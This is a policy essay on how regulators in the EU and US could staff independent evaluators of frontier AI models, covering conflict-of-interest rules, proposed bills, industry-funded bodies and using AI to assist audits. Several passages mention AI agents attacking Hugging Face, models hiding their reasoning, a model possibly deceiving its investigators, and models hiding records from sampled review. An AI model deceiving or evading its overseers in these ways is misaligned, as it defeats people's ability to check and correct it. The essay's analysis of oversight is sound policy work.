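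The office also buys outside expertise. METR has a contract to advise it on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR knows this subject well, but it relies on access and free tokens from companies the office regulates. This matters little while METR only advises on methods. To check Anthropic's account of its own models, the office would do better to use an evaluator that does not depend on Anthropic for access.

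### The sixty experts on the scientific panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel to advise the office. The panel can request information and formally alert the office to a risk that could affect the whole EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission invites applications and decides how many experts to appoint, up to 60. It filled all 60 places on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms.

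At least one member must come from each EU country and each associated country, such as Norway, and no country may have more than three. These minimums account for about half the places. At least 80 percent of the members must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 places for experts from the United States, Britain and everywhere else. The quotas help give the panel legitimacy across Europe, but they are unrelated to where people have learned to test frontier models.

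During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or be "in a contractual relationship" with one, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports. They must also declare other interests that could compromise their independence, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

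The rule clearly excludes a developer's current staff and paid consultants. It also excludes employees of thousands of companies that make ordinary AI products and have no stake in frontier models, but it admits most academics. The University of Cambridge lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo among the members, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems names three other researchers. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) also lists industry and technical auditing among the members' backgrounds.

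Someone who left a developer shortly before applying could join the panel and return to the developer when the term ended. Past jobs and shares must be declared, but the ban covers only current jobs and contracts. It seems unclear whether it covers employees of a testing company that sells evaluations to a developer. This matters because such people are among the few outsiders with recent experience of unreleased models.

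Members of an advisory panel can accept a strict ban on current ties more easily than the office's own staff, because they can keep their university posts and most of them would give up little. The American committee on reactor safeguards worked in a similar way, but the law required its review and the publication of its advice. The European panel's influence will depend more on how the office responds to its alerts.

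### Where the American proposals stand

No American regulator has comparable powers over AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Developers may therefore choose their auditors before Congress has decided what qualifications auditors need.

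Several proposals would make outside evaluation a legal duty, but none was law in early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override made it harmful overall. According to Transformer, the override also left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

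Obernolte and Trahan put much of the draft's oversight system into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally backed the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Two newer bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three current bills. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

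Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a regulator funded mostly by the industry. All these proposals depend on finding evaluators, and they differ in who would control those evaluators.

| Proposal | Who employs the evaluators | Who pays | Who selects them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | A licensed private auditor | The developer | The developer, from the licensed auditors | The developer, by switching auditors, or the government, by revoking the licence |
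| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Private verification organisations | The developer, in the July FRONTIER text | The developer, in the July FRONTIER text | The government can revoke a licence, in the July FRONTIER text |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | The government | The government | The government |
| Anthropic's draft | A private evaluator registered with the government | Usually the developer | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer |
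| Hassabis's plan | A new standards body | Mostly the industry, by funding the body | The standards body | The standards body |

### Licensed private auditors

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets out the licensing system in most detail. A large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year and have it audit the developer every six months. To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan for testing models and checking a developer's safety practices. The director of the American centre would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

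The auditor would have a legal right to see unredacted records and question staff, a right that OpenAI's current assessors lack. Its report would have to list any limits on its access. If it learned that an earlier finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the government. But the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public might learn less from them than from METR's voluntary assessments.

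The draft leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the centre's director. These would be hard to write, because an auditor whose income comes from a handful of developers would have to show that it was independent of them. The section on audits does not stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier licensed one. American law already limits this problem for financial audits. A listed company must announce a change of auditor, and its independent directors are responsible for hiring the auditor. Congress could copy both rules for AI without excluding any qualified people.

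The main protection against lenient auditors is the threat of losing their licences. The director would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, or if its methods became obsolete. The July version of the FRONTIER Act added a sensible exception for an auditor that had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. Without that exception, auditors would have good reason to avoid the riskiest developers. The threat would still be less convincing if only two or three auditors held licences, because revoking one might leave a developer with nobody to audit it.

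The draft would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits if a model they had audited caused a catastrophe. The protection would not cover deaths or serious injuries caused by an auditor's wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection would probably bring more auditors into the market, because a small non-profit could hardly insure itself against such claims, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

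*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text published by Trahan's office, would require two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety policy. The very largest would also need a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether the policy is good enough. This second check would apply to a developer that, over three years, has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

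The yearly auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, many of whom will have worked for a developer. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. These rules seem to let a former employee who still owns shares take part in the yearly audit if the auditor reports the conflict, much as Brundage and colleagues proposed.

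Because experts are scarce, the duty to obtain licensed assessments begins a year after the government first licenses an organisation with the capacity to do them. This avoids requiring companies to hire assessors before any are available. But if the government were slow to issue licences, or set the standard for independence so high that no organisation met it, the largest developers could go without these assessments indefinitely.

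The government would need its own experts to judge the applicants. The July bill would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing little to set up the under secretary's office. The Great American AI Act draft was more generous. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the American centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its regular budget, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The draft would also have let the centre pay experts up to the vice president's salary. A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise only $20 million.

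Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing private auditors will improve their methods faster than a fixed government test would. The July bill also included a safeguard against the risk that these auditors would become too close to the industry. The GAO would report every year on the market for them and on their independence, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

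There may be too few developers for this market to work. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. An auditor might get most of its income from one of the five. Competition could then push auditors to please developers rather than improve their tests.

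The revised FRONTIER Act still relies on private verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act also relies on them, but would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. An unfavourable finding could then delay a product worth billions of dollars, which would make each evaluation more valuable and put more pressure on the evaluator. If Schiff's bill lets developers choose and pay their evaluators, it will need especially strong protection for evaluators who report unfavourable findings.

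### Government evaluators inside the companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI developers to test models before the developers used them internally or released them. Developers could not choose, pay or dismiss the evaluators. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In an announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

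This is the closest American proposal to resident bank examination, and Congress would have to pay for it. If the government placed six people at each of five developers, as METR did at Anthropic, it would need 30 evaluators, close to half of the American centre's estimated staff. Rotating them between companies or giving them specialist support would require more people.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. They are right about the danger, but a new body could hardly recruit and clear its evaluators in a few weeks. Congress could reduce the delay by funding recruitment immediately and starting with the most capable models.

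Government employment also exposes evaluators to political pressure, as the American centre's troubles in 2026 showed. A developer could not dismiss a SAFE evaluator, but it could complain to the president's advisers. Evaluators would need some protection against dismissal for unwelcome findings, and a duty to publish their main results would make such dismissals harder to hide.

### Anthropic's draft

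Anthropic's bill would set the lowest barrier for evaluators, who would not need a licence. They would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the disasters listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

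Registration shows the government who the evaluators are, but not whether they are competent or independent. It would let new organisations start quickly, which is an advantage while experts are scarce, but it would also make it easy for a developer to find a lenient evaluator. Anthropic currently expects its embedded evaluators to be financially independent of it, so its own practice is stricter in this respect than the law it proposed.

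The evaluators would also have less effect on what a developer does. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise part of the draft.

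### A brokers' regulator as the model

Hassabis published his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

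A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to belong to FINRA. Its staff examine member firms and can fine or expel them. Its board has more governors from outside the industry than from within it, and member firms elect some of the industry governors. The SEC supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions. According to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical essay on Hassabis's plan, FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, including about $959 million in regulatory revenue from member firms.

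Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI instead of developers' executives.

An industry-funded body has practical advantages when experts are scarce. It could start before Congress passed a law, pay more than the civil service and raise far more money than the American centre receives. It would also employ its own examiners, so a developer could not replace a strict examiner as it could a private auditor. For a new overseer, that protection may matter more than whether the money comes from industry. Companies also fund the PCAOB, though most of the money does not come from the firms it inspects.

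FINRA has more than 3,000 members, which means few could seriously damage its budget by leaving. A body funded by about five developers would be much more exposed if one threatened to withdraw while membership was voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit both money and access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. They also warn of "composition drift" on FINRA-style boards. Outside members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so the board may lean towards industry even though its formal majority has not changed.

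FINRA's disciplinary record gives some reason for concern. According to Tech Trenches, the law professor Andrew Tuch read all its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers. None had been punished for advising on a public merger or a registered offering. Tuch called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. The absence of any cases about such central work suggests that FINRA was not looking very hard, although the small number of cases could also mean that there was little misconduct to punish.

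Hassabis would also have developers help design the first tests. The body would "eventually" write tests that the developers had not seen, but until then they would know the questions in advance, which may be the plan's most serious weakness. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations urged the Senate to make sure that government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards.

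Tech Trenches argues that the new body could get the expertise without the developers' help by using public money to pay their engineers enough to join. Britain's institute has recruited well on much lower pay, which supports this up to a point. But money alone might attract people who planned to use their time at the body to make better contacts before returning to a developer.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work. Outside money would pay for writing the safety standards, and the industry would pay for shared testing tools and could lend engineers to build them. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Scholarships tied to a period of service, stable careers and conflict rules would help make evaluation a profession instead of a step toward a job at a developer. Under this plan, insiders could help in the first months without judging their own employers. The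 evaluators would still have to keep the test questions from the engineers on loan, who would take what they knew back to the companies being tested.

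## How strict conflict rules can be before too few people qualify

All the American proposals assume that enough people understand frontier models and have no serious tie to a developer. Nobody seems to have counted these people, but a rough calculation can show which conflict rules exclude the most candidates and how far a new overseer could tighten its rules before it ran out of candidates.

### From 400 candidates to 28

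An oversight body can hire only those qualified people who pass its conflict rules and want the job. To estimate how many there are, start with everyone qualified. Multiply by the share who own no equity in a developer or would sell it, then by the share outside any cooling-off period, and then by the share who would accept the pay. With hypothetical figures:

400 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 28

The equity rule leaves 280 people, the cooling-off rule reduces that to 140, and the pay reduces it to 28. All four inputs are made up, so the 28 can't be used as a forecast, but it is useful for comparing the effects of changes.

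| Change | Calculation | People available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 28 |
| No equity rule | 400 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 40 |
| A shorter cooling-off period that frees half the people it barred | 400 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.2 | 42 |
| No cooling-off period | 400 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.2 | 56 |
| Pay that twice as many people accept | 400 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 56 |
| Half as many qualified people again | 600 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 42 |

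In this example, better pay adds as many people as abolishing the cooling-off period. A government that wants strict rules may therefore be able to keep them by raising salaries.

Rearranging the formula gives the strictest conflict rules a body can apply and still hire enough people. Suppose a body needs the 30 evaluators that the draft SAFE AI Act might require. If 400 people are qualified and 20 percent of them would accept the pay, the body has 80 candidates before it applies any conflict rule. The rules must let through at least 30 of them, or 37.5 percent. The rules in the example let through 35 percent, or 28 people, so they are slightly too strict. If 40 percent would accept the pay, the body would have 160 candidates and could exclude about four in five. In practice, the rules must exclude fewer people than these figures suggest, because other overseers want to hire the same candidates.

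If a conflict rule is so strict that too few people qualify, it could increase the industry influence it was meant to prevent, because von Knebel argues that understaffed regulators rely more on the industry.

### Why the three shares depend on one another

Multiplying the three shares treats them as independent, which they aren't. In the example, the equity rule excludes 120 people and the cooling-off rule excludes 200, and multiplying assumes that 60 people fall into both groups. But people who left a developer recently are also the most likely to still hold its stock. If all 120 were among the 200, the two rules would leave 200 people instead of 140, and 40 would take the job. If the groups did not overlap, only 80 would remain and 16 would take it.

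The proportion of candidates who accept the pay also depends on the other rules. Someone who has to sell their shares gives up any future gains and may want a higher salary in return. But an engineer who has already sold shares for millions of dollars may hardly care about the salary.

A head count also hides a loss of quality, because a cooling-off rule excludes the people whose knowledge of a developer is most recent.

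Cooling-off periods after staff leave, like those in OpenAI's scheme for its assessors, don't disqualify anyone from being hired, but they make the job less attractive. They may still be worth having. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry during their final year in office. An overseer could make the wait easier to accept by paying people during it. If a body of 30 lost six people a year and gave each of them six months' pay on a $300,000 salary, it would spend $900,000 a year. A well-funded regulator could afford that, but it would be a lot for the American centre on its present budget.

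### Recusal and rare skills

Recusal usually excludes far fewer people than a ban on hiring former developer staff. Suppose a body has 30 assessors, and 18 of them came in equal numbers from three developers. The six from each developer would sit out reviews of that developer, leaving 24 assessors. A hiring ban would have left only 12 for every review.

Now suppose that only six of the 30 can tell whether a model learned to hide its reasoning during a training run, and that four of the six used to work for the developer under review. If the conflict rule excludes those four, nobody can check one remaining expert's work when the other is ill or busy. Experts with the same rare skill are likely to share a former employer, because people learn such skills at the few companies that use them.

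Shareholdings can cancel the benefit of recusal. An assessor who still owns shares in one developer may gain when a rival gets a bad report, so they have a conflict in reviews of rivals too. If all 18 kept their shares, they would have to stand aside from reviews of all three developers, leaving only 12 people, the same as under a ban. Paul Christiano's recusal from all model evaluations, not only OpenAI's, makes sense for a similar reason. A new body should therefore normally require people to sell their shares before it relies on recusal.

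The oversight body should also list who holds each rare skill and where they learned it. If most of them came from one developer, the body should recruit the next person with that skill from somewhere else. Until then, a recused specialist could answer written questions from the remaining two without seeing the draft findings, although a confidentiality agreement with the old employer might limit the answers.

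### Real figures for supply and pay

Evidence on the size of the qualified pool is limited. In an online analysis in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure is a poor measure of the qualified pool because many safety researchers have never tested a company's safeguards, and some security engineers outside the field could learn to do it fairly quickly.

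The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, the American centre probably has fewer than 70 employees and METR has about 35, for a total of roughly 200 people. A new body of 30 would need about one more person for every seven who already work at these three.

METR's hiring is the best evidence of a shortage. Beth Barnes told Business Insider in summer 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people, according to a Chinese summary of the article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR was offering up to $503,000 a year, and Barnes wanted a team several times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about models' internal reasoning.

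METR was already advertising high pay around 2024, when one listing gave a range of $209,000 to $555,000. In early 2026 its listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional people, and that summer its listing for *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offered $328,000 to $579,000. These are different jobs, so the ranges can't show whether pay has risen, but they do show that salaries of half a million dollars have not ended the shortage.

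METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that pay was close to the companies' but came without equity. For anyone at a developer whose value is rising quickly, the missing equity may be most of the gap. Public bodies are further behind. The British institute pays at most £145,000, well under half of METR's top salaries.

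METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest, which is much milder than a ban on recent developer staff, so strict conflict rules are probably not the main cause of its staff shortage. A government body with lower pay and stricter rules would probably find hiring harder still. But hiring may be easier for other employers than METR's experience suggests, because METR is choosy and much of its work is research that a regulator would not need to do.

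Some insiders might be willing to move. 金融界 reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up equity, and many of the signatories may lack the right skills. Still, if one in fifty joined an overseer, it would gain 26 people, nearly as many as in the hypothetical pool. Painter thinks more company staff would come once there was a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. A new body's legal powers might therefore be enough to attract people whom METR can't.

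### Training newcomers

New graduates rarely own shares in a developer or need a cooling-off period, so training them can enlarge the pool without weakening any rule. The quickest way to train them is on the job. METR advertised an internship that paid $150 an hour, ran from 31 August to 18 December 2026 and could lead to a permanent post. It wanted people who knew more about language models than the average engineer, but gave more weight to evidence that they learned quickly than to any particular experience.

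An intern can help with software within weeks, but probably needs a year or two of supervised work to learn to judge whether a developer has left something out of a safety case. The number of supervisors therefore limits how fast a body can grow. If ten experienced evaluators each took one intern per four-month term, they would train 30 beginners a year but have less time for their own assessments.

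Nguyen and colleagues propose service scholarships based on a model that American intelligence agencies use to compete with private pay. The first recruits might take several years to arrive, but the required service would keep them for a while. Ordinary fellowships don't require service, so a developer can hire the best trainees as soon as they finish, and a trainee who hopes for such an offer already has a reason to please the developer. Trainees also pick up their teachers' assumptions, so a programme taught entirely by former developer staff would pass on some of the outlook that conflict rules try to keep out.

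### Academics and people from other fields

Academics could help sooner, because a body can appoint a panel or buy a few days a month of a professor's time within several months, without the professor having to leave the university. Von Knebel considers expert panels quick and cheap to set up, but their membership matters. An EU expert group that wrote ethics guidelines for AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and it dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight".

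Many academics also have ties to industry. *AI Talent Market Dynamics*, an online wiki article, estimates that 30 to 40 percent of top AI professors left for industry, took extended leave or accepted joint appointments between 2019 and 2025. The estimate is rough and combines very different arrangements. A professor who has left can no longer teach future evaluators, while one with a joint appointment may still teach but has an employer to declare. Other academics depend on companies for research money or computing power. An overseer could reduce that dependence by letting academics use its own computers, which would cost money but require no change to its conflict rules.

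Specialists from other fields are often the quickest to hire for a narrow task. A security engineer can attack a monitoring system without having trained a model. METR has looked for talent well outside AI safety. *METR*, a page on the website of the popular mathematics video channel 3blue1brown, has a programming puzzle in which readers can either make a piece of code run faster or try to cheat without an AI reviewer noticing. Cheating undetected takes much the same cunning as finding a flaw in a test.

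These recruits bring few ties to developers, but colleagues who know AI have to choose their tasks and explain the results. If all those colleagues came from one company, the recruits might investigate only what that company considered important. It would help to have people from at least two developers, and one person from outside those companies, plan the work.

### Accenture and Anthropic

By far the largest plan to enlarge the pool comes from a developer. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, in which Ian Hogarth once held shares, leads the work. It will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess whether the models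 do what people intend.

The two sums come to about $400 million a year, 40 times the American centre's regular budget. If each evaluator cost $1 million a year including computing, which is only a guess, the money could support 400 people. Anthropic has not said how much will be spent on staff. Some of the money could go to hiring evaluators away from METR or the British institute, which would leave the total number of evaluators unchanged.

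Accenture can probably supply some testers within months, because Faculty already employs AI specialists. Building a larger workforce would take years. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which few safety researchers have. But helping a bank install a chatbot doesn't prepare consultants well to spot a misleading safety case, and Accenture would have to train most of them to do that.

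Money is the main problem with the arrangement. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although the company acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) announced a commercial deal the year before, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and the two companies would form a joint business group. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out an evaluator with this much other business with the developer.

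Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small non-profit might not be. But the loss would hurt the people running Accenture's Claude business much more than the company as a whole, and they could pressure their colleagues in evaluation. Having many other clients didn't improve Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron.

Anthropic and Accenture plan to work with other evaluators and developers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026), which could make the plan more useful to the public. If Anthropic paid part of its billion into a fund controlled by an independent board, the board could train evaluators who had nothing to sell to any developer. Accenture's evaluators would be better suited to helping with tools and training than to judging Claude or its competitors, because they would not be neutral about any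 of them.

### Letting AI do part of the work

AI systems can already write test software, run thousands of trials and search records too long for people to read, and using them doesn't require anyone to sell shares. If they halved the human hours in each assessment, 28 people could do the work of 56, the same gain as abolishing the cooling-off period in the earlier example.

AI models would help much less with the rarest skills. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such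 as programming. An overseer could therefore use them to save a good deal of engineering time immediately, but should not yet rely on them to decide what to test.

The best models for the job usually belong to the companies under oversight. METR faced this problem when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scathing blog post, points out that METR analysed the evidence with an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, using about $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI. METR's investigators acknowledged that their method was not robust to the model deceiving them. This does not mean that it did, but a regulator would be unlikely to let a model under investigation analyse the evidence.

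Even an honest model may not recognise misbehaviour that its training rewarded, and its developer can change it or withdraw access. A model from another developer would reduce these risks, although models trained in similar ways may share blind spots, and the first developer may object to a rival's system reading its secrets. An overseer could avoid that objection by running a downloadable model on its own computers. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading closed models at cyberattacks, so one may be good enough to read records.

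People can also check the model's work by hiding known examples of misbehaviour in the records and counting how many it finds. They could also read a random sample of the records it passed as harmless. If they read 300 and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the passed records contained a problem that a careful reader would notice. But in a million passed records, that could still leave almost 10,000 with problems. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect common failures, but it could easily miss a few important records that the model hid.

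Better models also make more work for overseers. METR reported the November results in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". An overseer that saves time by using AI may have to spend much of it building harder tests.
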